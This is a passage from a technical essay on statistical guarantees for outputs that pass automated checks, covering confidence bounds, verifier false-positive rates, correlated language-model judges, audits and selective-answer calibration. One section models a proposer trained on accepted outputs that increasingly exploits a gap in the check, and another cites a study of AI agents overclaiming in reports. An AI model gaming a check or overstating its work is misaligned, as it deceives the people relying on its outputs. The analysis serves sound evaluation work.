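Splitting β over all 1,000 prompts makes all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − β, so the developer can drop any prompts for any reason. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) gives a less conservative correction. If the developer keeps S of the 1,000 prompts, each kept prompt gets a bound with confidence error β × S/1,000. The expected share of false certificates among the kept prompts is then at most β, whatever rule the developer used to choose them.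 This correction works with Hoeffding bounds. An older procedure by Benjamini and Yekutieli also allows Clopper–Pearson bounds, but it restricts how the developer may choose prompts.

If the developer keeps 500 prompts, the confidence error for each is 0.025 instead of 0.00005. With δ = 0.01 and a 5% target, a prompt needs 11 acceptances out of 20 instead of 14. A prompt with A_s = 0.6 meets the lower requirement 76% of the time and the higher one 25% of the time. The guarantee is weaker because, on average, up to 5% of the kept prompts may have false certificates, and all the accepted outputs for those prompts could be bad. With one output per prompt, the expected bad share is therefore at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

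*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives (μ − α)/(1 − α) as the minimum share of inputs a system must decline to reduce its error rate from μ to α, however good its uncertainty scores are. If the bad share after unlimited retries really is 51%, reducing it to 5% means declining at least 48% of prompts, which is almost all the hard ones.

The two-pilot method for choosing K also works for choosing prompts. If you pool the second pilot over the remaining prompts, its guarantee again covers only their average.

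### Shrinkage estimates

A developer with few proposals per prompt can also borrow information from the rest of the dataset. Shrinkage pulls each prompt's observed share towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the prompt has less data. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) does this for the success rates of an agent's skills by adding imaginary successes and failures to the real counts:

estimate = (a + successes) / (a + b + trials).

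The estimate varies less from sample to sample but is biased towards a/(a + b). The paper shows that it has lower squared error than the raw share for a range of intermediate success rates, though the raw share can be better near 0 and 1. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared several shrinkage estimates of per-prompt success rates, and its own estimate had the lowest squared error.

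On hard prompts, the bias makes δ/A_s too low, so it understates how many accepted outputs could be bad. In the half-and-half dataset, suppose the developer adds ten imaginary proposals to each prompt's results, with the average acceptance rate of 0.455. A hard prompt with no acceptances in 20 proposals then gets an estimate of 4.55/30 = 0.15, fifteen times its true rate. The calculated limit on the bad share is 6.6%, although every accepted output for that prompt could be bad.

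Confidence intervals built around shrinkage estimates don't solve this. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the standard 95% intervals can contain as few as 74% of the true values. The paper's robust intervals contain at least 95% on average, but they are most likely to miss for units far from the overall average, here the hardest prompts. In a study of American neighbourhoods, the robust intervals were on average only 12–25% as long as ordinary ones. But if each interval must contain its own true value 95% of the time, no method can shorten ordinary intervals by more than 15% on average. The theory also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for 20 pass-or-fail results with a rate near zero.

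*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) makes the same tradeoff in medical-style subgroup analysis, where its intervals are 15–50% shorter but may miss the true effect too often for some subgroups. Shrinkage is therefore useful for deciding which prompts get more attempts or for forming groups, provided the developer certifies those groups with new proposals and an ordinary lower bound.

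## When the check passes work that is wrong

The guarantees so far concern a proposal's success probability q, the chance that a single trial succeeds. More trials give a more precise estimate of q, but a wrong output can have a high q. Suppose a program fails only on an empty list, and the unit tests never include one. The program passes every trial, so its q is 1. The ratio δ/A limits only the share of accepted proposals with a low q, so it doesn't limit the share that are wrong in this way.

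Accounting for correctness requires two more numbers. The check's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a correct proposal passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a wrong one passes. Both rates apply to the complete check, including all K trials and the threshold. With enough trials, δ can be one in a million while the FPR is 30%.

### The precision ceiling

Let p be the share of proposals that are correct. In these terms, the acceptance-rate formula from Watts and Sokol is

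A = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

and the precision, the share of accepted proposals that are correct, is p × TPR / A.

Now suppose a system draws up to N proposals for a prompt and returns the first that passes. The probability that attempt n is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − A)^(n−1) × p × TPR. Adding this up over all N attempts gives

P(the system returns a correct output) = (p × TPR / A) × [1 − (1 − A)^N].

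The bracket is the probability that at least one of the N attempts passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the whole expression approaches the precision but never exceeds it. With TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the system returns a correct output 45% of the time with one attempt and 74% with three, but more attempts can't raise this above 82%. If only 5% of proposals are correct, the limit is 19%.

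For a check that never rejects correct work, the acceptance rate and the FPR together determine the error rate among accepted outputs:

error rate = FPR × (1 − A) / [A × (1 − FPR)].

If the check has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, meaning it passes 5% of wrong outputs, then 5% of accepted outputs are wrong when half of all proposals pass, and 47% are wrong when a tenth pass. If only 5% of proposals pass, every accepted output is wrong.

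Moving the passing threshold changes the TPR and the FPR. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and *ROC-n-reroll* proves that this curve determines the accuracy of resampling on each problem. For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio FPR/TPR, so a stricter threshold raises precision only if it reduces the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the accuracy ceiling on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used each benchmark's original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts would have given lower accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4o. One accepted program was supposed to return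 the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

### More attempts, more false passes

In the same experiments, the error rate among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts allowed. As with the retries described earlier, programs that pass on later attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where correct programs are rare.

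To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty, c, for a wrong one that passed. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the precision on the remaining tasks is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, the precision must be above 80%, and the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. The error rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

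In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by the number of attempts needed to get an accepted solution. Three mathematics PhDs re-examined 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group. Each solution went to one examiner, who didn't know which group it came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted solutions per group.

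| Attempts needed | False according to humans (95% interval) | False according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% (19–38%) | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% (26–45%) | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% (39–59%) | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals calculated from the sample sizes. The rise from 28% to 49% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 100 solutions per group are too few to distinguish 28% from 35%. The first group contains only problems where exactly one of the first two solutions passed, so the figures don't cover the easiest problems.

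These figures depend on what counts as false. The instructions for the language models require sound reasoning, so a solution with the right final answer fails if it skips an important step. Rao and colleagues publish no separate instructions for the human experts. But every accepted solution had a final answer that matched the reference, so most of the false ones probably reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The error rate is therefore likely to be much lower for a developer who needs only final answers. The higher figures matter to a developer who trains a model on the full solutions.

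One language model judge found roughly half as many false solutions as the humans did, and the other found about a quarter as many. But in all three evaluations, the share of false solutions rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 from the first group to the last. A language model may therefore be useful for finding the riskier prompts even if it badly underestimates the risk.

Rao and colleagues explain the rise with the earlier error-rate formula, assuming that wrong solutions pass equally often on every problem. That assumption predicts too steep a rise. If 28% of accepted solutions are wrong when half of all solutions pass, the formula predicts that 84% are wrong when a quarter pass, a plausible pass rate for the hardest group. The observed error rate was 49%, which suggests that wrong solutions to harder problems match the reference answer less often.

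In another experiment, they replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions that matched the references. The model found matches for 4.3% of the corrupted answers with two attempts per problem, and for 28.1% with sixteen. After four rounds, the model trained with sixteen attempts was still more accurate (19.1% against 12.7%), probably because it had about four times as much training data. The harm from more false passes doesn't always outweigh the benefit of more correct examples.

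### When extra votes repeat the same mistake

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* uses a majority vote over repeated calls to reduce a judge's FPR, treating the judge's TPR and FPR as fixed for a given task. If the judge had a 47% chance of accepting each wrong answer on each call, a majority vote over nine calls would accept 43% of wrong answers. In practice, that chance varies from answer to answer because some wrong answers are much more convincing than others.

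*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) presents SPLIT, a method for dividing a computing budget between generating answers and checking them. In SPLIT, each answer has its own probability of approval, which is the same as q. As the number of calls grows, a majority vote accepts almost every answer with q above one half and rejects almost every answer with q below one half, whether or not the answer is correct.

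The effect on precision follows from writing it as

precision = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × FPR/TPR].

Going from one call to a majority of K calls therefore lowers precision exactly when

FPR with K calls / FPR with one call > TPR with K calls / TPR with one call.

Iyengar illustrates this with a population in which 40% of answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a q of 0.75 and the rest have a q of 0.05. Of the correct ones, 90% always pass and 10% never do. The table adds results for nine calls.

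| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 47% | 90% | 56% |
| Majority of nine | 57% | 90% | 51% |
| Majority of very many | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| All nine approve | 4.5% | 90% | 93% |

Voting makes the error rate worse here because the judge approves most wrong answers more than half the time. Requiring unanimous approval solves the problem only because the correct answers that pass at all pass every time. If every correct answer instead had a q of 0.6, a majority vote over many calls would raise precision from 46% to 53%, while requiring nine approvals out of nine would cut it to 13%. The developer can't tell these cases apart without some answers of known correctness.

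Iyengar also tested majority votes on real answers from Llama 3.1 70B, using recorded verdicts from eight language models as judges. Each call picked one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, so the condition for lower precision held. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling fell only from 0.718 to 0.717.

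On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 0.569 to 0.638. With 64 answers per question, the system returned a correct one 4.8 percentage points more often.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging sixteen evaluations raised accuracy to 77.5%, from 74.7% with a single evaluation. Averaging reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias unchanged. Some judges have little random variation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 eight times on each of 774 reports by AI agents, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 cases. This shows that the verdicts are reproducible but not that they are correct.

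#### Using several different judges

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges are worth about

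k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Changing the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

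*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found even stronger agreement on a deliberately difficult sample of 84 cases where a cheaper scoring model was confident and wrong. Three language models given these cases repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from their general tendencies. Human raters had disagreed on many of the cases, so some of the shared errors may reflect uncertain labels.

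### When checking with a model pays off

Lu and colleagues measured how much a judge would improve a solver's accuracy if the solver had unlimited attempts. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another family. To test whether this measure predicts real improvements, they paired 12 models as solvers and judges in all 144 combinations and let each solver try up to ten times. The predicted gains correlated with the observed ones, more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

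A judge accepted wrong answers more often when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Training for reasoning made Qwen models better at judging other model families but more likely to accept their own mistakes. Self-checking probably brought small gains partly because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

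Kohli found that judges from the same family shared only slightly more errors than judges from different families. Lu and colleagues compared a judge with the model that wrote the answer, so the two findings are compatible. A judge from a different family than that model is therefore a sensible first choice, but adding several more may bring little benefit.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. They were smaller for questions that depend on factual knowledge, because judging an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it.

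Self-checking can still help when a system compares many answers. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports that sampling more answers and having the same model check them steadily improved results, and lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro predates most reasoning models, and Lu and colleagues also found that self-checking helped older model families more.

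A check can also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues with one unchecked attempt. Rejecting any repair that a model rated below 0.5 reduced the share fixed to 25.1%, because the check discarded some correct repairs and nothing replaced them.

### When trials are not independent

A convincing wrong answer doesn't violate the assumptions behind Hoeffding's inequality. If a judge accepts it 75% of the time, its q is 0.75, and repeated calls on it can still be independent, so the limit on proposals with a low q still holds. Other faults can make the inequality fail, and most leave signs in the pilot.

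| Fault | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software reuses a stored result | Every proposal scores 0 or K, and new runs disagree with the old ones | Turn off storage, or count the results as one trial |
| All trials of a proposal use one random seed | The same, once the seed changes | Draw a new seed for every trial |
| Every proposal uses the same list of seeds | Some trial numbers succeed unusually often across the pilot | Draw a new seed for every trial |
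| The judge sees its earlier verdicts | Successes and failures come in long runs | Start each trial in a fresh context |
| The proposer sees why earlier drafts failed | Later drafts pass more often than first drafts | Treat the whole sequence of drafts as one unit |

Setting the temperature to zero also makes almost every score 0 or K, but new runs then give the same results as the old ones. The guarantee still holds, though the extra trials add almost no information. The developer can make them more informative by choosing the judge's wording at random from a fixed list for each trial. Then q is the average success probability over those wordings, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

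The developer can use the order of the results to test whether successive trials are dependent. If a proposal's trials are independent and have the same chance of success, every ordering of its successes and failures is equally likely. With x successes in K trials, the average number of switches between success and failure is 2x(K − x)/K, so a proposal with five successes in ten trials should average five switches. The developer can add up the switches over the whole pilot and compare the total with totals from random shuffles of each proposal's results. Too few switches suggest that one result influences the next. The test cannot detect stored results because they contain no switches to count.

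Trials can also share a temporary condition, such as an overloaded server that causes timeouts. Kohli's formula for judges also applies here, with r as the correlation between trials of the same proposal in the same session. If r is 0.1, the share of successes in 57 trials varies as much as it would in nine independent trials. To restore the guarantee, the developer can spread the trials equally over several independent sessions and use the number of sessions in place of K. Many short sessions give a much tighter bound than a few long ones. At a margin of 0.2, the false-pass bound is 79% for three sessions of 19 trials and 1% for 57 independent trials.

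### When the model or the prompts change

Pilot results apply to the models, prompts and check used in the pilot. If the developer later replaces the proposer, both A and the FPR can change. The acceptance rate is easy to monitor. Suppose 60 of 200 proposals passed in the pilot, but only 40 of the next 200 pass. If the true acceptance rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

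A stable acceptance rate doesn't show that the error rate is stable. Suppose half of the original model's proposals are correct, and the check passes 90% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Half of all proposals pass, and 90% of those are correct. If a new model is correct 40% of the time and its mistakes are more convincing, the check might still pass 90% of correct proposals but now pass 23.3% of wrong ones. Half of all proposals would still pass, but only 72% of those would be correct.

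Wrong outputs from better models are often more likely to pass a check. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as replicating Stroebl and colleagues, but they used "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which was lower for stronger models. Both trends can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 87% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs accepted, the figure is about 4%.

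For judges that give scores, changing the threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would give. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to change, so the developer would have to add tests.

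A developer can handle a change in the mix of prompts more easily with a valid lower bound for each group. The new overall bound is the average of the group bounds, weighted by the new shares. Suppose the bounds are 0.8 for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones. If the share of hard prompts rises from 50% to 90%, the overall bound falls from 0.45 to 0.17. With δ = 0.01, the limit on proposals with a low q rises from 2.2% to 5.9%. Reweighting works only if the prompts within each group, the proposer and the check stay the same. Otherwise the developer needs a new pilot, and new labelled examples to measure the FPR.

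### Training the proposer on accepted outputs

A proposer trained on accepted outputs learns to produce whatever passes the check, including convincing mistakes. In a simple model, the proposer exactly reproduces the distribution of accepted outputs after each round of training. Each round therefore multiplies an output's probability by its chance of passing and divides it by the acceptance rate, A.

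Suppose 60% of the original outputs are correct and pass 90% of the time, 39% are ordinary mistakes that pass 5% of the time, and 1% exploit a gap in the check and always pass.

| Training rounds | Correct outputs | Outputs that exploit the gap | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 57% |
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 87% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 91% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% | 95% |

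Training helps at first because it removes ordinary mistakes. After that, outputs that use the exploit become more common relative to correct ones in every round, because they pass the check slightly more often. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so δ/A keeps falling even as the outputs get worse. Real training doesn't reproduce the accepted distribution exactly, so the number of rounds is only illustrative.

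*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies this kind of loop in systems that search for new results, such as proofs or molecules. It shows that repeatedly favouring accepted outputs can make the system neglect valid results it hasn't yet found. Pulling each new model back towards a fixed original model limits this effect but doesn't remove the mistakes the check has already accepted.

Their analysis also shows that a check may need to become stricter as the search continues. If N is the probability of generating a valid result that is new and W is the probability of generating a wrong one, the share of newly accepted items that are wrong is approximately

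FPR × W / (TPR × N + FPR × W).

Suppose half of the sampled outputs are wrong (W = 0.5), and the check accepts 1% of wrong outputs (the FPR) and 100% of valid ones (the TPR). If 10% of outputs are both valid and new (N = 0.1), about 5% of newly accepted items are wrong. When easy discoveries have run out and N is 0.001, 83% are wrong. Bringing that share back to 5% would require an FPR of about 0.01%. Avestimehr and colleagues count wrong items each time the check accepts them but count each valid result only once, so the formula applies when repeated discoveries have no value.

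One warning sign is an acceptance rate that rises during training while results on a separate test stay flat or get worse. The developer has to keep that test out of training and model selection, or the proposer can adapt to it too. Running a new pilot after each round restores the guarantee about q for the new proposer, but detecting a rise in the FPR requires outputs known to be right or wrong.

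## Auditing accepted outputs directly

A developer can use the ratio δ/A to infer the quality of accepted outputs from how the check works. One who already has accepted outputs can instead measure the quality of a random sample of them. This audit does not require δ or A, and it can detect errors that the ratio does not account for.

### One fresh trial per accepted proposal

The audit that takes the least work draws n accepted proposals at random and runs one new trial on each. The chance that a randomly chosen accepted proposal succeeds is the mean q of the accepted distribution, so the number of successes is binomial with that probability. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound used in the pilot applies unchanged. If all 300 proposals in a sample succeed, the mean q is at least 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.990, with 95% confidence.

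In the running example, a pilot of 200 proposals with 57 trials each produced 60 acceptances, and the formula guaranteed a mean q of only 0.57. If each accepted proposal gets one fresh trial and 54 of the 60 succeed, the guaranteed mean rises to 0.81. This audit adds 60 trials to the pilot's 11,400.

The sample should come from the finished set of accepted outputs, in the proportions the developer will use. The audit then accounts for retries, hard prompts and rewritten drafts, which all required corrections to δ/A.

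The trials that led to acceptance can't serve as the audit, because the check selected proposals that did well in them. Suppose every proposal has a true success rate of q = 0.7 and the check requires at least four successes in five trials. Accepted proposals would then have an average recorded success rate of 86%. Three hundred of them would supply 1,500 trials and a lower bound of about 0.85, well above the true rate of 0.7.

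#### Why this bounds only the mean

One trial per proposal can't show how q varies between proposals. If every accepted proposal has q = 0.9, about 90% of the fresh trials succeed. The same happens if three quarters of the proposals always succeed and the rest have q = 0.6. If a q of 0.6 counts as bad, 25% of the proposals are bad in the second case and none are in the first, but the audit results have the same distribution.

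A very high mean limits the share of bad proposals. Each bad proposal fails at least 40% of the time, so their share is at most (1 − mean)/0.4. A mean of 0.99 limits the share to 2.5%, but a mean of 0.81 limits it only to about 47%. Showing that at most 5% are bad takes 149 fresh trials without a failure, which is unrealistic if even good proposals succeed only 90% of the time.

The developer could also repeat the whole check on each accepted proposal. A bad proposal fails the second check with probability at least 1 − δ, so the share of bad proposals is at most the second check's failure rate divided by 1 − δ. If all 60 proposals pass again, the upper bound on that share is 4.9%. Repeating the check takes 3,420 more trials. The formula δ/L is better for bounding the share of proposals with a low q, because it already gives 0.3% with exact binomial probabilities.

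### Trusted labels

Fresh trials miss the same kinds of error as the check. A labelled audit replaces the trial with a trusted judgement of whether the output is correct, such as an expert's opinion or the result of a much larger test suite.

If x of n sampled outputs are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is the (1 − β)-quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a developer needs to label 59 outputs if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, or 124 if two are wrong.

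This audit can expose a faulty check. In the earlier simulation of repeated training, 12% of outputs exploited a gap in the check after 20 rounds, so a sample of 60 labelled outputs would contain about seven that did.

The bound is reliable only if the labels are accurate. If the labeller misses half of the wrong outputs, the true error rate can be twice the bound. Rao and colleagues tested two language model judges. One found about half as many false solutions as human experts did, and the other about a quarter, so a 5% bound based on labels from such judges could correspond to a true error rate of 10% or 20%.

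### CIC

A labelled audit tests a check whose strictness the developer has already set, but labels can also help the developer set it. CIC, the method by Dong and Shinnou mentioned earlier, uses labels to set the uncertainty threshold below which a language model answers. It uses an uncertainty score instead of the share of successful trials. In most of their experiments, this score is semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning.

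The method has five steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of questions with reference answers. Record the model's answer to each question, its uncertainty score and whether it is correct.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the n answers whose scores are at or below it, and the x errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, using either Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding, with a confidence error of γ for that threshold.
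4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.
5. Answer new questions only when their scores are at or below the chosen threshold.

The theorem divides the total confidence error among the candidate thresholds, though the printed algorithm omits this correction.

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration answers, four of them wrong. At γ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.5% and the Hoeffding bound is 10.7%. With a 5% target, only the Clopper–Pearson bound is low enough to certify the threshold.

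#### Failed calibrations and answers kept

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They split each dataset randomly into calibration and test halves 100 times. A calibration fails if no threshold meets the target. The table gives their TriviaQA results.

| Model | Failures at 5%, Hoeffding | Failures at 5%, Clopper–Pearson | Answers kept at 10%, Hoeffding | Answers kept at 10%, Clopper–Pearson |
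|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 34 | 38.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 4 | 74.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 0 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 100 | 0 | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 99 | 42.5% | 56.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 0 | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 90.4% | 93.7% |

At the 5% target, 652 of 700 calibrations failed with Hoeffding's bound and 137 with Clopper–Pearson. On CommonsenseQA, 515 failed with Hoeffding's bound and 220 with Clopper–Pearson. At the 10% target, no TriviaQA calibration failed, and Clopper–Pearson kept 3 to 14 percentage points more answers than Hoeffding's bound. At the 20% target, the choice of bound made no difference because every model's error rate was below 17% even when it answered every question.

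Hoeffding's bound does poorly at strict targets for the same reason it does poorly in pilots with few acceptances. Even with no errors, it needs 600 accepted answers to certify an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 59 for Clopper–Pearson. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, it needs 1,665, while Clopper–Pearson needs no more than 200.

The meaning of "kept" in these results isn't entirely clear. Dong and Shinnou define it as the share of all test answers that the model gives. An earlier paper on a method called LEC, discussed below, reports almost identical figures for the same models and bounds, but defines them as the share of correct answers kept. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, but the comparison between the bounds holds either way.

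A threshold found only after many failed calibrations may not meet its error target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, the Clopper–Pearson method found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all calibrations, including those that return none, so the share of returned thresholds that are bad can be higher than that limit. A developer who reshuffles the data until a calibration succeeds will therefore tend to select a split where the measured error is low by chance.

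#### What the score must provide

No bound can certify a low error rate if the most confident answers contain too many errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) reports that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero. No entropy threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

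When Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds tuned to strict error targets produced error rates well above those targets. They used the observed calibration error without a confidence bound, so sampling error may explain part of the excess. Adding a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity generally brought error rates closer to the targets, but training the classifier also requires labels.

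A developer can use CIC's procedure to set the passing threshold τ, with the number of successful trials as the score. In a check with 29 trials, the developer could fix six candidate thresholds in advance, the whole numbers from 24 to 29. Dividing β = 0.05 among them raises the number of error-free labels needed for a 5% target from 59 to 94.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives similar minimums for ten thresholds and a total confidence error of 10%. A threshold must accept at least 44 calibration answers to certify a 10% error rate, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%. These minimums assume no errors among the accepted answers.

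### Average and high-confidence guarantees

Several recent methods control the error rate among accepted answers, but their guarantees differ. A high-confidence guarantee limits how often calibration produces a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. An average guarantee limits only the mean error rate across possible calibrations, so the threshold a developer uses may well have an error rate above the target.

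#### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) aims for a high-confidence guarantee using the same two bounds as CIC. Its formal rule accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also meets the target. Taken literally, this rule never certifies anything at useful targets, for the same reason that a CIC scan certifies nothing if it stops at its first failure. The implementation, as described, picks the largest threshold that passes, which requires a correction for searching over thresholds.

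One of their results seems to contradict CIC's because the scoring counts a split as zero if its test error exceeds the target. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version scored 0.92 for correct answers kept, against 0.79 for Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's on the same data, so it can't keep more answers. For its score to be 0.13 higher, test error must have exceeded the target in at least 13% of the Clopper–Pearson splits.

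A valid bound can appear to fail on the test half because that half has its own sampling error. A normal approximation suggests that this happens to a valid 95% bound in about 12% of equal splits. Violation rates in such experiments are therefore hard to compare directly with the bound's stated error probability.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to language model judges and chooses two thresholds together. The paper acknowledges that a high-confidence guarantee for the chosen pair requires correcting for the search over pairs, but reports that the uncorrected version also controlled errors in its experiments. The correction can greatly increase the number of error-free answers needed. With 500 calibration examples there are up to 250,000 pairs, and certifying an error rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence then takes 147 accepted answers without an error,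 instead of 29.

#### LEC

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, replace the confidence bound with a simpler condition. If a threshold accepts n calibration answers with x errors and the target is α, it passes when

x + 1 ≤ αn.

At a 5% target error rate, 20 accepted answers with no errors are enough for LEC. With 200 accepted answers, LEC allows nine errors, while Clopper–Pearson allows four. For nine errors in 200, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 7.7%.

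LEC is designed to give only an average guarantee, and the counterexample described earlier shows that even this can fail. In return, it keeps more answers. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA at a 5% target, LEC kept 71.9% of correct answers and Clopper–Pearson kept 62.4%, while Hoeffding yielded no threshold.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* measured the drawbacks of the weaker guarantee. It compared several rules at a 15% target, using two models on CoQA, a conversational benchmark, and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. The ranges below cover the four combinations of model and dataset.

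| Rule | Intended guarantee | Average error | Splits above target | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at most 15% | none | 16.1–17.0% | 61–72% | 56–67% |
| LEC | average | 14.5–14.8% | 18–27% | 46–65% |
| A-CRC-QA | average, in the limit of a large calibration set | 13.7–14.5% | 7–14% | 43–62% |
| Clopper–Pearson | high confidence | 11.6–12.6% | 1–3% | 35–55% |
| Hoeffding | high confidence | 10.2–11.1% | 0–1% | 30–49% |

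LEC's average error was just below the target in every case, but around a fifth to a quarter of its thresholds gave an error above the target on test data. An organisation that calibrates hundreds of systems might accept that, but a developer with one dataset to clean should prefer the high-confidence rule, even though it accepts about ten percentage points fewer answers.

#### Conformal risk control

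*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a general way to guarantee that the loss meets a target on average. The method adds one imaginary worst-case example to the calibration data and picks the loosest setting whose average loss still meets the target. The proof requires each example's loss to move in only one direction as the setting changes. The paper shows that, without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

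The error rate among accepted answers doesn't satisfy the condition, because accepting another correct answer lowers it and accepting another wrong one raises it. The share of all questions that receive a wrong accepted answer does satisfy it, since loosening the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers accepted. But limiting this share to 5% when the system answers a quarter of questions still allows 20% of the accepted answers to be wrong, because the share is divided by the acceptance rate, as δ is in δ/A.

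Replacing each example's loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter setting forces the condition to hold. This restores the guarantee but makes the method very cautious. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, the system accepted only 13% of answers on CoQA and 19% on MedMCQA with this change.

The paper's own method, A-CRC-QA, applies the same idea to the average loss instead of each example's loss. It accepted 46% and 59%. On CoQA, it exceeded the target in 26% of splits with 100 calibration examples and 12% with 1,500.

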